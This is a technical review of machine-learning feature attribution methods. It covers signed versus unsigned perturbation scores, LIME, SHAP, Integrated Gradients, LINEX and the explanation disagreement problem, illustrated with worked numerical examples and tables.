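The study's other experiment used the feasibility encoding on a program with five variables and three constraints, and reported scores for two points. The first point is infeasible because its value for the third constraint is 1.51, above the limit of 1.44. All four methods concentrated their scores on the last three features, which contribute most to the violation. The second point is feasible but close to the limits of the second and third constraints. The second feature had the smallest scores for this point. The last three features matter for the third constraint, and the first feature matters for the second constraint.

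Busch and colleagues note that the permutation score differs in sign from a directed score at the feasible point. If the constraint weights are positive, raising a variable uses up more of each limit, so a directed score is negative on both sides of the edge of the feasible region. The permutation score is positive at a feasible point because a random move can only lose feasibility. It is negative at an infeasible point, where a move can only gain feasibility, and so happens to match the sign of the slope there.

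The methods' agreement on which features matter is encouraging, but it comes from only two points, and readers must judge it by colour. Each method also has its own colour scale, which hides differences in size. Saliency's scores were all below 0.01, but they should have been exactly zero because the true encoding is flat at both points. They were nonzero because the network approximates the jump smoothly. Busch and colleagues consider these scores useful because the ratios between them still contain information. They are probably right about these two points, but the information exists only because the network is imperfect, so a better network would provide less of it.

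### Explaining a network instead of a formula

None of the four methods needed a network. LIME and the permutation score require only outputs, which the encodings supply exactly, and the other two require slopes, which the continuous encodings have almost everywhere. The network adds approximation error at the edge, where the comparison is most interesting. The slope of the true absolute boundary distance changes sign at the edge and is undefined there, so Saliency's zero comes from the network rounding off the kink. LIME's zero and the permutation score's strong response would appear without a network, as the two-sided steps in the table do.

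In 2025 the same four researchers published an expanded version of the study, *Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings*, which defends the use of networks. They point out that a network can learn any of the encodings and lets a user apply every attribution method. The true output is also known, so a user can check the network's prediction at a point before trusting its scores. This check is worth doing, but it doesn't test the network's slopes. An error of 0.001 × sin(1000x) never changes the output by more than 0.001, but it can change the slope by as much as 1.

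The article also explains the networks' low overfitting by saying that a continuous encoding should give a point between two others a value between theirs, but continuity doesn't imply this. For example, two points on opposite sides of an edge can both have an absolute boundary distance of 0.1 while the point between them has a distance of 0. The explanation therefore fails at the valleys and peaks that distinguish the methods.

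### The published version and a companion study

*Elucidating linear programs by neural encodings* illustrates the two-variable program with a craftswoman who divides her day between making tables and wooden horses, with limited time and wood. She plans work for an apprentice who may do a little more or less of either task than she asked. To tell if a plan is too close to the limits, she can check whether the permutation score on the absolute boundary distance is negative.

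An undirected score suits her purpose, since she is worried about deviations in any direction. However, the article explains the sign backwards. It says a negative score means that a random deviation reduces the distance to the boundary on average, but its footnote defines the score as the original output minus the new one. A negative score therefore means that the distance increases on average, as it does at (1, 1.5), where a step of 0.1 in x₁ either way raises it from 0 to 0.1. Her check still works, because plans near the boundary get negative scores.

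The article also tests a program with 10,000 variables and 30 constraints. The network predicted feasibility correctly 78% of the time, against 66.67% for always choosing the more common answer. Integrated Gradients and Saliency mostly gave sensible signs for the features with the largest scores. Variables that help satisfy a constraint tended to get positive scores, and those that use up a limit tended to get negative ones. But for one of the infeasible example points, the network predicted a feasibility of 0.53, which is close to a guess.

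The researchers did not find the LIME and permutation results for this program "very useful or interesting" and left them for future work. Those two methods used the same kind of perturbations but differed in Directedness, so a large program would have been a good test of the distinction. The researchers don't explain what went wrong. Two likely difficulties are that a linear fit with 10,000 coefficients needs more than 10,000 perturbed copies, and that changing one variable in 10,000 usually has little effect on feasibility.

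A further experiment added the constraints' limits to the network's inputs. The most attribution went to the limit that the point exceeded if the point was infeasible, and to the limits closest to being exceeded if it was feasible. This comparison includes all four methods, but again the reader has to judge them by eye. The article repeats the two conjectures about how the methods are related without proving either.

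In a companion study from the same group, *Machines Explaining Linear Programs*, Steinmann, Zečević and colleagues (2022) attributed the program's optimal solution directly to its weights and limits, without using the encodings. They applied four methods (Saliency, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and a modified form of occlusion) to 12 small cases of four standard problems, such as packing a knapsack and finding a shortest path. The methods often gave reasonable explanations, but completeness and other standard properties no longer held, and programs with several optimal solutions caused problems. The study included neither LIME nor feature permutation, so it can't confirm the comparison by Busch and colleagues.

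Steinmann and colleagues judged their results by hand because, they note, there are no correct attributions to compare them with. The encoding experiments also lack correct values for importance, but they do have them for direction. The encodings are known formulas, so one can calculate the true effect of a small increase at each of a map's 7,300 pixels, except those on a kink or a jump. Busch and colleagues could have counted how often each method's sign matched that of the true effect, or reported a correlation between the Saliency and LIME scores. Instead, in both versions of the study, they call the two methods "indistinguishable" at small perturbations, based on maps from one two-variable program. Those maps illustrate the difference between directed and undirected scores well, and the algebra of peaks and slopes independently supports it, but the maps don't measure how often the methods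 would agree on a model whose shape is unknown.

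## Adding direction to a perturbation score

Busch and colleagues made two conjectures about how their methods are related. The first was that LIME approaches the gradient as perturbations shrink, which holds for smooth models if the fit has no penalty. The second was that if someone were to "insert" direction into the permutation score, it would behave almost identically to LIME and, for small perturbations, to the gradient. Both LIME and the permutation score run the model on nearby points, and Busch and colleagues thought their results look so different mainly because of Directedness.

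### Dividing each change by its step

The conversion needs only the signed step, which the permutation method already produces and then ignores. For a feature i of an input x:

1. Swap in the neighbour's value, as before, and keep the step d, which is the neighbour's value minus the original one.
2. Reverse the sign of the permutation result, since the method subtracts the new output from the original. This gives the output change.
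3. Divide the output change by d.
4. Average over the m repeats.

converted score = (1/m) × Σⱼ [ f(x with xᵢ moved by dⱼ) − f(x) ] / dⱼ

For the model x₁ × x₂ at the input (3, 2), a neighbour at (4, 1) gave permutation results of −2 and +3, although the output rises with both features. The output changes have the opposite signs, +2 and −3. Dividing them by the steps, +1 and −1, gives the correct slopes, +2 and +3.

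A step of zero would mean dividing zero by zero, so the user has to skip any repeat in which the neighbour has the same value. This almost never happens with continuous features but often does with counts.

### Four steps of 0.1

Busch and colleagues illustrated the conversion with four perturbations, each changing one feature by 0.1. They also replaced LIME's ridge regression with ordinary regression. The converted permutation scores were then identical to LIME's.

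The result is easy to reproduce by hand with the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁²x₂. We start at the input (1, 2), where the output is 2, and move each feature up and down by 0.1.

| Move | Output change | Change divided by step |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ up | +0.42 | 4.2 |
| x₁ down | −0.38 | 3.8 |
| x₂ up | +0.10 | 1 |
| x₂ down | −0.10 | 1 |

The ordinary permutation scores are −0.02 and 0. The converted scores are 4 and 1, and a regression on the same four points also gives 4 and 1.

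### When the two calculations agree

Call each output change divided by its step a ratio, rⱼ. The converted score is the plain average of the ratios. A regression line forced through the input itself has the slope

Σ dⱼ × (output change)ⱼ / Σ dⱼ² = Σ dⱼ²rⱼ / Σ dⱼ²

This is also an average of the ratios, but it weights each one by its squared step. If all the steps are the same size, the two averages are equal.

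An ordinary regression also fits an intercept, so its line need not pass through the input. The intercept does not change the slope if the steps sum to zero. If each run moves only one feature, the product of any two features' steps is zero in every run, so the regression can be calculated separately for each feature.

The results are identical for any function when each run moves one feature, all of a feature's steps are the same size, and there are as many steps up as down. The illustration meets all three conditions. Busch and colleagues acknowledge that the match is "not generally true", but report that the difference is barely visible in most other cases.

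The balance matters for all the features at once. Suppose a model's output is 2x₁ plus a curve in x₂, and the input is at the curve's peak, where moving x₂ by 0.1 in either direction lowers the output by 0.01. If x₁ is perturbed only once, by +0.1, a regression with an intercept on the three perturbed points gives x₁ a slope of 2.1, while the converted score is exactly 2. The regression's slope is too high because the two x₂ steps set the intercept at −0.01, so the regression attributes a rise of 0.21 to the x₁ step instead of 0.2.

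### Unequal steps at a peak

At the peak of x(4 − x), where x = 2, a step of d changes the output by −d². A step of +0.1 changes it by −0.01 and a step of −0.5 changes it by −0.25, so the ratios of output change to step are −0.1 and +0.5.

| Calculation | Weights on the two ratios | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Converted permutation score | 1 to 1 | 0.2 |
| Regression through the input | 1 to 25 | 0.48 |
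| Regression with an intercept | 1 to 5 | 0.4 |
| True slope | | 0 |

All three calculations give a positive slope at a point where the function is flat, because the longer step went down the left side of the hill. The slopes also differ by more than a factor of two. Some implementations include the unperturbed input as a third point in the regression, which changes the slope with an intercept to 0.43.

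Making both steps ten times smaller makes every error here ten times smaller. No choice of weights is best in general. With steps of +1 a third of the time and −0.5 otherwise, the fitted slope at this peak is −0.5, but the averaged ratio is exactly 0. On a quadratic curve, the averaged ratio is wrong only if the mean of the steps is nonzero, while the regression through the input is wrong if the mean of their cubes is nonzero.

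Statisticians had considered the weights well before this. Gelman and Pardoe (2007), in *Average Predictive Comparisons for Models with Nonlinearity, Interactions, and Variance Components*, divided the change in a model's prediction by the change in one input and averaged the results over a population. They weighted each ratio by the length of its step because very short steps can give unstable ratios. They counted only increases in the input, since adding increases and decreases together would make both the total change and the total step zero. For the two steps at the peak, their weighting gives 0.4.

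### Jumps, penalties and joint perturbations

The instability is worst near a jump. Suppose the model outputs 1 when x ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, and the steps are drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5. The table gives the expected scores for two inputs just above the jump.

| Input | Averaged ratio | Ratios weighted by step length | Regression slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.61 | 1.60 | 1.44 |
| 0.001 | 6.21 | 2.00 | 1.50 |

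As the input approaches the jump, the averaged ratio grows without limit, because smaller steps can cross the jump and these contribute larger ratios. A step of −0.002 that crosses it, for example, contributes a ratio of 500. The regression slope never exceeds 1.5. Tree models consist entirely of jumps and flat stretches, so a converted score for them should use one of the weighted averages.

With ridge regression, the scores no longer match, even in the original illustration. Each feature's squared steps sum to 0.02, so adding a ridge penalty with weight 1 to the sum of squared errors multiplies LIME's scores by 0.02/1.02. The scores of 4 and 1 become 0.078 and 0.020. This shrinkage is presumably why Busch and colleagues switched to ordinary regression for the comparison.

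A deeper difference is that LIME moves several features at once, so dividing the output change by one feature's step makes no sense. For 2x₁ + 3x₂, a joint step of +0.1 in x₁ and −0.3 in x₂ changes the output by −0.7, and dividing by 0.1 would give x₁ a slope of −7 instead of 2. A regression can separate the two effects, but dividing by the step works only if each run moves a single feature.

Even with unlimited samples, the two methods can measure different slopes. For x₁x₂² at (0, 0), moving x₁ alone never changes the output, so its converted score is 0. LIME also moves x₂, and the slope for x₁ is positive wherever x₂ isn't zero. If the steps are independent and uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, LIME's expected score for x₁ is 0.083. Agarwal and colleagues proved that LIME's fitted slope under Gaussian noise is the gradient averaged over noise in every feature. The gap arises because the conversion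 averages over changes in only one feature.

The gap closes as the steps shrink, because the converted score and unpenalised LIME both approach the gradient of a smooth model. The second conjecture is therefore true in the limit for smooth models, but the exact match in the illustration is a special case. Experiments would be needed to show how close the scores are at practical step sizes.

### More a redefinition than a repair

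In the conjecture relating the permutation score to LIME, dividing by the step adds direction to the score but also removes information. The undirected mean keeps the even part of the output change, which is the same for steps up and down, while the converted score keeps the odd part, which changes sign when the step is reversed.

The bank's model, x(4 − x), illustrates the trade-off for applicants with one, two and three credit accounts. The last row is for a feature the model ignores.

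| Input | Effect of one more | Effect of one fewer | Permutation score | Converted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account | +1 | −3 | +1 | +2 |
| Two accounts | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Three accounts | −3 | +1 | +1 | −2 |
| Unused feature | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three applicants get the same permutation score. After conversion, the applicant at the peak gets the same score as a feature that does nothing. Busch and colleagues thought one might prefer the permutation score because it responds to a maximum, so the conversion removes the property they had in mind.

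A converted permutation score is an average of Morris's elementary effects, taken around one input instead of across the whole input space, so it isn't a new measure. Anyone who wants a slope can compute it directly, without a permutation method.

The ratios still reflect the curvature before they are averaged. For x₁²x₂, the ratios of 4.2 and 3.8 differ because the curve gets steeper as x₁ rises. At a peak, the ratio is negative for a step up and positive for a step down. Anyone converting the score should therefore keep the individual ratios, or at least their spread.

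### Features that cannot increase

The conversion requires a feature whose values have an order and a distance between them, and a word in a sentence has neither. Coding the word's presence as 1 and its absence as 0 makes deletion a step of −1, but dividing by −1 just gives the undirected occlusion score.

Covering part of an image with a grey square brightens the dark pixels and darkens the light ones, so the change has no single sign across the patch.

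Unordered categories are harder still, because there may be many of them. Three colours make three possible pairs, and each pair can change in two directions. Gelman and Pardoe suggest either reporting each pair separately, with the step set to 1 by convention, or averaging over all the pairs. Averaging requires discarding the signs, so they use the root mean square. They applied this averaging method to a model of prison sentences for 8,446 people convicted in 39 US counties. Moving a case from one county to another changed the predicted probability of prison by a root mean square of 0.32. This is a large effect, but it has no sign because counties have no natural order.

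A perturbation score can still have a sign if the user chooses which category to switch to. In *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022) switch an observation to a chosen category and record the change in the prediction, without dividing by anything. For a Boston district away from the Charles River, the score is the change in predicted house value if the district bordered the river. The software paper *fmeffects* (2023) uses the same definition and gives the example of switching every dry day to rain. The package excludes days that were already rainy because their effect is zero by construction and would pull the average towards zero. The sign describes the effect of switching to rain, so the reader needs to know the chosen category to interpret it.

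### Two numbers instead of one

Given the table for the bank, it seems sensible to report both scores for ordered features. Together, the slope and the mean change distinguish all four rows, and mirrored steps provide both from the same model runs.

Sensitivity analysts still report the signed and absolute means of the elementary effects together, for instance in *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) and *Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025). *More compared with paper*, a page of notes on software for Gelman and Pardoe's comparisons, explains that the software also shows an absolute version next to the signed one by default, for every kind of input. Unlike the slope and the mean change, these pairs can't distinguish a peak from a valley.

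Another option is to report the effects of increasing and decreasing the feature separately. If the two steps are equal in size, these effects contain the same information as the slope and the mean change, since either pair can be calculated from the other. They are easier to read, though, as in "One more account lowers the score by 3, and one fewer raises it by 1."

Scholbeck and colleagues argue for this kind of score over derivatives. They choose a step that is meaningful to the user, such as one kilogram of body weight (−1 for a decrease), and report the change in the prediction without dividing it by the step. This change is exact for any model. Estimating it from a derivative requires extending the tangent to another value, and in one of their illustrations the resulting error is almost as large as the true change. For a decision tree, the derivative is nearly always zero, but a step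 long enough to cross a jump in the prediction gives a nonzero effect.

An exact change between two points can still hide what happens between them. An applicant who goes from one account to three sees no change in the score, which is 3 at both ends, although it reaches 4 on the way. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore report a non-linearity measure beside each effect:

1 − (mean squared distance from f to the straight line between the endpoints) / (mean squared distance from f to its own average)

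The measure of fit is 1 if the function is a straight line and negative if a flat line at the function's average would fit better than the line between the endpoints. Going from three accounts to four gives 0.96, so the drop of 3 is close to a steady decline. Going from one to three gives −5, which clearly shows that the effect of zero comes from a rise and a fall that cancel out.

Larger steps can also move inputs outside the range of the training data. Scholbeck and colleagues trained a random forest on a curve between −5 and 5 and calculated the effect of adding 1 to each input. For inputs above 4, the step went outside that range and the effects became irregular. The researchers advise against interpreting these effects.

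### Locally invariant explanations

Another way to handle conflicting directions is to leave the feature out. Dhurandhar, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) proposed LINEX, a variant of LIME that does this, in *Locally Invariant Explanations*. They wanted to advise people who want a different decision, and they point out that it makes little sense to tell one loan applicant to raise their salary and a nearly identical applicant to lower it.

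LINEX makes two or more sets of perturbed copies of the input, called environments, and assigns a linear model to each. The final score is the sum of the models' coefficients. LINEX adjusts each model's coefficients in turn so that the sum fits that model's environment, while capping the absolute value of every coefficient.

Suppose the best slope for a feature is 3 in one environment and 1 in the other, and the cap is 5. The first model raises its coefficient to 5, and the second sets its own to −4, which makes the sum 1, the best slope in the second environment. If the best slopes are 3 and −1 instead, the second model would need −6 to bring the sum to −1, but the cap stops it at −5, so the sum is 0. Dhurandhar and colleagues proved that, for two environments with independent features and a loose limit on the total size of the scores, slopes of opposite sign always give zero and slopes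 of the same sign always give the smaller one. LIME would give some kind of average.

The published version of the paper includes an example function that rises abruptly and then falls along one feature, and rises gently along the other. Dhurandhar and colleagues explained a point near the end of the abrupt rise, using a narrow and a wide environment. For the abrupt feature, the slopes fitted in the two environments were −0.033 and 0.084. Pooling the environments gave 0.029, and LINEX gave 0. For the gentle feature, LINEX gave 0.093, close to the separate slopes of 0.098 and 0.102.

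The method drops a feature when its fitted slopes have different signs across environments. This is not quite the same as the gradient changing sign nearby. For x(4 − x) at x = 1, the expected slope is +2 in symmetric environments of any width, even those that extend well past the peak. Whether a feature is dropped also depends on how the user builds the environments. For sin(x) − 0.2 sin(10x), a long wave with a ripple, the fitted slope at zero changes sign between noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2. Environments with those two levels would give 0, while levels of 0.2 and 0.5 would give 0.71.

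In tests, LINEX made signs more consistent on some datasets. Dhurandhar and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where a feature's signs are evenly split across similar inputs, to 1, where they always agree. With random perturbations, LINEX scored 0.80 on the iris flower dataset, against 0.65 for LIME, and both scored 0.98 on medical expenditure data. With realistic perturbations on the CIFAR10 photographs, LINEX scored 0.68, against 0.55 for a LIME variant called MeLIME. Zero attributions lower a method's score, so LINEX didn't gain simply by dropping features. The scale doesn't measure accuracy, since a method that gave every feature a positive attribution would score 1.

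Experts reviewed LINEX's scores for a financial institution's fraud detector and found that the scores, especially their signs, made sense for 913 of 1,000 invoices. This is encouraging for usability, but the experts compared the signs with their own knowledge of fraud. If the model had learned a relationship backwards, a faithful explanation would have looked wrong to them.

### Choosing a score for advice or for dependence

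When the person can specify a realistic step, reporting upward and downward effects separately is the best choice for advice on what to change. The applicant with three accounts learns that closing one raises the score by 1. The converted score of −2 has the right sign but would overstate this gain as 2.

LINEX is more cautious, which helps if the model is erratic near the input and wrong advice would be harmful. However, similar people sometimes need opposite advice. The applicant with one account should open another and the applicant with three should close one, so a method that gave both the same direction would be wrong about one of them. The salary example is convincing because nobody expects a higher salary to count against a borrower.

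Finding out what a prediction depends on is a different task, and LINEX is poorly suited to it near a decision boundary. Dhurandhar and colleagues show six clothing images where blanking out MeLIME's top-ranked pixels changed the predicted class, in three cases from sneaker to sandal, while blanking out LINEX's did not. They describe such cases as rare, and LINEX's pixels mattered more over the whole test. But an auditor may be looking for exactly those features whose effects reverse nearby.

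The converted permutation score can also cancel to zero at a peak, even when the feature changes the output, and the original score can do so on a steady slope. An auditor who wants one number per feature is better off with the mean absolute output change, which is zero only if none of the steps changed the output. It also works for counties, deleted words and masked patches, where the changes have no direction.

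## Whether methods that record direction agree

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always ran several attribution methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. They didn't expect the scores to match, since 24 thought scores from different methods were not comparable. Most compared which features ranked highest (21 people), whether the signs matched (19) and the order of the top features (18).

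Two methods can give a feature opposite signs and both be correct. This may explain a case that one interviewee called a clear disagreement, in which one method counted a bankruptcy towards a loan denial and another counted it against. Suppose a model adds 0.5 to the risk of denial for a past bankruptcy, and 10% of applicants have one. For an applicant without a bankruptcy, the slope is +0.5, but a method that uses the average applicant as its baseline gives 0.5 × (0 − 0.1) = −0.05. The slope is positive because a bankruptcy would raise the risk, and the second score is negative because not having one lowers the risk slightly relative to the average.

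### Six measures of agreement

Krishna and colleagues used the interviewees' answers to define six metrics, each of which compares two lists of scores for the same prediction. Four of the metrics compare only the top k features from each method, ranked by the size of their scores regardless of sign.

For example, for the model f(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ at the input (−1, 0.5, 3, 2), the gradient gives the scores 4, 3, 2 and 1. Occlusion with a baseline of zero gives −4, 1.5, 6 and 2. With k = 3, the gradient's top features, ranked by absolute value, are x₁, x₂ and x₃, and occlusion's are x₃, x₁ and x₄.

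| Metric | Definition | Gradient against occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Number of features in both top-k lists, divided by k | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | The same, counting only features with the same position in both lists | 0 |
| Sign agreement | The same as feature agreement, counting only features with the same sign in both lists | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, counting only features with the same position and sign | 0 |
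| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation between the two rankings of a chosen set of features, here all four | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both methods put in the same order | 1/2 |

These are poor results for two methods that have both described a linear model correctly.

### Counting signs and converting scores

Sign agreement can never exceed feature agreement for the same k. Both metrics count features that appear in both methods' top-k lists and divide by k, but sign agreement counts only those with the same sign in both.

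Converting one method's scores changes the lists themselves. Dividing each occlusion score by the feature's difference from its baseline gives 4, 3, 2 and 1, the same as the gradient, and all six metrics rise to 1. The conversion corrects the sign of x₁'s score and the ranking, since occlusion had put x₃ first only because its value was large.

Busch and colleagues proposed a conversion of this kind when they conjectured that a permutation score with direction added would behave like LIME. A conversion can also remove agreement. For this model, occlusion and Integrated Gradients give identical scores, but converting only one set makes them differ.

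### What the metrics showed in 2022

Krishna and colleagues applied the metrics to six methods: the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, gradient times input (the slope multiplied by the feature's value), LIME and KernelSHAP. KernelSHAP estimates SHAP values by fitting a weighted linear model to inputs with features switched on and off.

One of their datasets was COMPAS, which describes criminal defendants with seven features and labels them as high or low risk of reoffending. The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other, as did gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but the methods in one pair disagreed strongly with those in the other. The first two methods give slopes, while the other two multiply a slope by the feature's value or its distance from a baseline.

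On a classifier of news topics, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much more closely. Their feature agreement was 0.95 and their sign agreement was 0.92, so about 97% of the patches in both top lists had the same sign. Both methods switch patches on and off, which gives their signs the same meaning. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a rank correlation of 0.001.

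Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of the seven COMPAS features. Two random top-five lists would share 71% of their features on average and always at least 60%, so the higher feature agreement on COMPAS partly reflects how few features there were. The rank agreement of two random lists would average only 0.14. For the news texts, which averaged about 44 words, it would be about 0.02, so a value just below 0.1 is low but better than chance.

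The researchers also surveyed practitioners about how they settled disagreements in their own work. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements, seven used personal rules of thumb, such as preferring the more recent method, and five had no way to settle them. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model.

### Eight methods as linear fits

Han and colleagues explain much of this disagreement by showing that eight popular methods all do the same thing with different settings. Each method fits a linear model g to the original model f by minimising

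the average of loss(f, g, x, ξ) over random perturbations ξ of the input x

The methods differ in the neighbourhood, which is the distribution of the perturbed inputs, and in the loss, which measures how badly g matches f there. The loss uses the squared difference between either the outputs of f and g or their slopes.

The last column of the table shows each method's result for the bank's model, f(x) = 4x − x², when the applicant has three credit accounts and the baseline is zero accounts.

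| Method | Neighbourhood | What the fit matches | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added to the input | Outputs | −2 |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added to the input | Slopes | −2 |
| Gradient | Gaussian noise that shrinks to zero | Slopes | −2 |
| Gradient times input | Input multiplied by a number just below 1 | Slopes | −6 |
| Integrated Gradients | Input multiplied by a number between 0 and 1 | Slopes | +3 |
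| LIME with on/off features | Features switched on or off, with more weight on copies closer to the input | Outputs | +3 |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched on or off, with weights from the Shapley formula | Outputs | +3 |
| Occlusion | One feature switched at a time | Outputs | +3 |

Four scores are negative and four are positive, so a user who let the methods vote on the sign would get a tie.

Agarwal and colleagues proved that C-LIME and SmoothGrad, which have different losses but the same Gaussian neighbourhood, give the same expected scores for any model without jumps. The positive scores come from neighbourhoods that reach the baseline.

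Five of the methods multiply the slope by the feature's value. Han and colleagues trace this to the fit, where g takes the multiplier or the on/off switch as input instead of the perturbed feature value. Correcting this removes the final multiplication from Integrated Gradients, leaving the average slope along the path, and turns gradient times input into the plain gradient.

With the correction, all eight scores are signed, and they take only two values. The first four methods give −2, the slope at three accounts. The other four give +1, the average slope between zero and three accounts. The two values are now in the same units but still have opposite signs.

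Moving the baseline closer to the input removes the conflict. The average slope between a baseline b and three accounts is 1 − b, so it falls from +1 for a baseline of zero to 0 for a baseline of one and −1 for a baseline of two. A hypothetical baseline of 2.9 accounts, which no applicant could have, would give −1.9, almost the same as the gradient.

The same division appeared when Han and colleagues explained a neural network trained on life-expectancy data. SmoothGrad and the gradient gave similar scores, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input formed a second group. Each group did better in tests that perturbed the inputs the way its own methods do, so the result of a deletion test can depend on how it removes features.

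### No free lunch, but sometimes a single sign

Han and colleagues also proved what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let D be the smallest worst-case loss that any linear model can achieve over all possible inputs. However small an explanation's maximum loss is in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its loss reaches D or more.

The explanation is a linear model, so its worst-case loss over all inputs is at least D. The proof holds for any neighbourhood that includes the input where this loss occurs.

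For the bank's model between zero and four accounts, the best line is flat at 2 and is never off by more than 2, so D is 4 in squared loss. The gradient at three accounts gives the line 9 − 2x, which is exact there but off by 9 at zero accounts, a squared loss of 81.

The theorem limits how well a single line can fit, but a single sign can still be correct everywhere. No line fits the curve x²/2 everywhere between 0 and 4, yet the curve only rises, so every neighbourhood in that range gives a positive slope. The bank's curve rises and then falls, so the sign depends on the neighbourhood. If the model is linear, D is zero and one set of slopes is correct everywhere.

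Han and colleagues conclude that it is futile to look for the best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* goes further and argues that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That is too pessimistic for someone with a particular change in mind, whose question has a definite answer. A fourth account would lower the applicant's score by 3, so only the methods that give the feature a negative score have the right sign for that change.

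### Baselines and preprocessing

Methods that compare an input with a baseline can also disagree with each other. In *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, Koenen and Wright trained a network on simulated data from the formula Y = X₁ + X₂ + X₃² + X₄ plus noise, where X₂ has mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Integrated Gradients gives X₂ an average score of about 2 when the baseline is zero and about 0 when the baseline is the mean.

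If the network has learned the formula exactly, the two sets of scores for X₂ differ by a constant, so they correlate perfectly across inputs. But they have opposite signs whenever X₂ is between 0 and 2, which happens for about 48% of inputs.

Preprocessing matters because it determines what a baseline of zero means. Koenen and Wright simulated data with 12 equally strong features, trained 200 networks for each setting and correlated each method's scores with the features' true contributions. Most methods agreed when the continuous features were standardised, which makes a baseline of zero equal to the mean. Without standardisation, methods with a zero baseline did worse, especially on non-linear effects. Coding categories as 1, 2, 3 and so on caused similar problems. Using the feature means as the baseline largely solved the problem for methods that let the user choose one.

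Koenen and Wright conclude that different baselines are the main cause of disagreement. This seems right for the size and ranking of baseline methods' scores, but their test can't show that the signs agree. Constant shifts don't affect correlation, so the two sets of scores for X₂ would correlate perfectly.

The conclusion also doesn't extend to the gradient and SmoothGrad, whose correlations with the true contributions were inconsistent for continuous features and sometimes negative for categorical ones. This isn't a flaw, because both methods measure slopes, which aren't meant to track a feature's contribution. In another simulation, where only 10 of 20 features affected the outcome, the gradient separated those 10 from the rest almost perfectly for linear effects and categorical features.

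Correlated features, which these simulations did not include, can make methods disagree even when they all use the same baseline. *GRANITE* (2026) gives an example in which the feature x₄ enters the model only through the term 2x₄. If a method removes x₄ by substituting values drawn without regard to the other features, its score for x₄ is a straight line in x₄. If the method accounts for which values normally occur together, the correlation between x₃ and x₄ adds a curved component. The GRANITE method searches for regions of the input space in which such explanations agree.

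### Attribution scores inside a language model

Researchers can test scores more directly inside a language model, because they can change one of its internal features and observe the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed did this in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), using GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and sentences from film reviews. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a long list of features, most of them inactive at any one time. Researchers hope that each feature stands for something a person can recognise.

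They trained two classifiers (probes), one linear and one a small neural network, to tell positive from negative reviews using these features. They then attributed the probes' outputs to the features with SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, subtracting the average input so that it served as the baseline.

For the neural probe, the three methods ranked 116 features fairly similarly. The rank correlation was 0.80 between Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 between Integrated Gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient times input. These figures use absolute scores, so they don't show whether the methods agreed on signs.

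Next, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised each feature inside GPT-2 and measured the change in the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They calculated two correlations between these changes and the attribution scores. The importance correlation uses absolute values, and the directional correlation keeps the signs.

| Probe | Score | Importance correlation | Directional correlation |
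|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input (identical) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weight | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Neural | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Neural | Integrated Gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Neural | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

The three methods therefore agreed with one another much better than with the measured effects. Four correlations in the table remained significant after correction for the number of tests: the directional correlation of 0.41 and the importance correlations of 0.26, 0.28 and 0.28.

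The simplest score, the weight that the linear probe gives to a feature, produced the best directional result. This weight is a slope, so it is a directed score that describes the effect of raising a feature, as Xie and Al-Moubayed did. The other methods multiply the slope by the feature's distance from its average, which reverses the sign whenever the feature is below average.

Averaging the scores over 2,000 sentences, as in the table, makes this worse. For the linear probe, each average equals the feature's weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activity in those sentences and its mean activity in the 100 baseline sentences. Both groups are random samples from the same reviews, so the difference is only sampling error and its sign is nearly arbitrary. Because the scores for single sentences largely cancel in the average, the directional correlation of −0.05 is expected and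 is weak evidence against them.

### Why importance and direction need separate tests

Xie and Al-Moubayed compared single-sentence SHAP scores, which they call local, with the averaged scores, which they call global. For each of 100 sentences, they switched off features one at a time and checked which scores better predicted the effects. (Both kinds of score still use a baseline, so "local" here means only that the score belongs to one sentence.)

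The local scores at first predicted importance better, with a correlation of 0.41 against −0.27 for the linear probe. But many features with high global scores were inactive in the sentence being tested, and switching off an inactive feature changes nothing. The table shows the correlations for active features only.

| Probe | Property | Local scores | Global scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Importance | 0.20 | 0.29 |
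| Linear | Direction | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural | Importance | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| Neural | Direction | 0.09 | −0.44 |

The local scores lost their advantage on importance and, for the neural probe, did clearly worse than the global ones. They kept their advantage on direction for both probes. Xie and Al-Moubayed therefore treat importance and direction as separate properties, since averaging can preserve which features matter while destroying the signs. A single test of whether scores are "faithful" would not show this difference.

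The local directional correlations of 0.14 and 0.09 are still weak. The negative global correlations also need cautious interpretation, because all 100 sentences shared one list of global scores for each probe. The very small p-values show that the gap was consistent across sentences, but not that it would recur with a different sample of baseline sentences.

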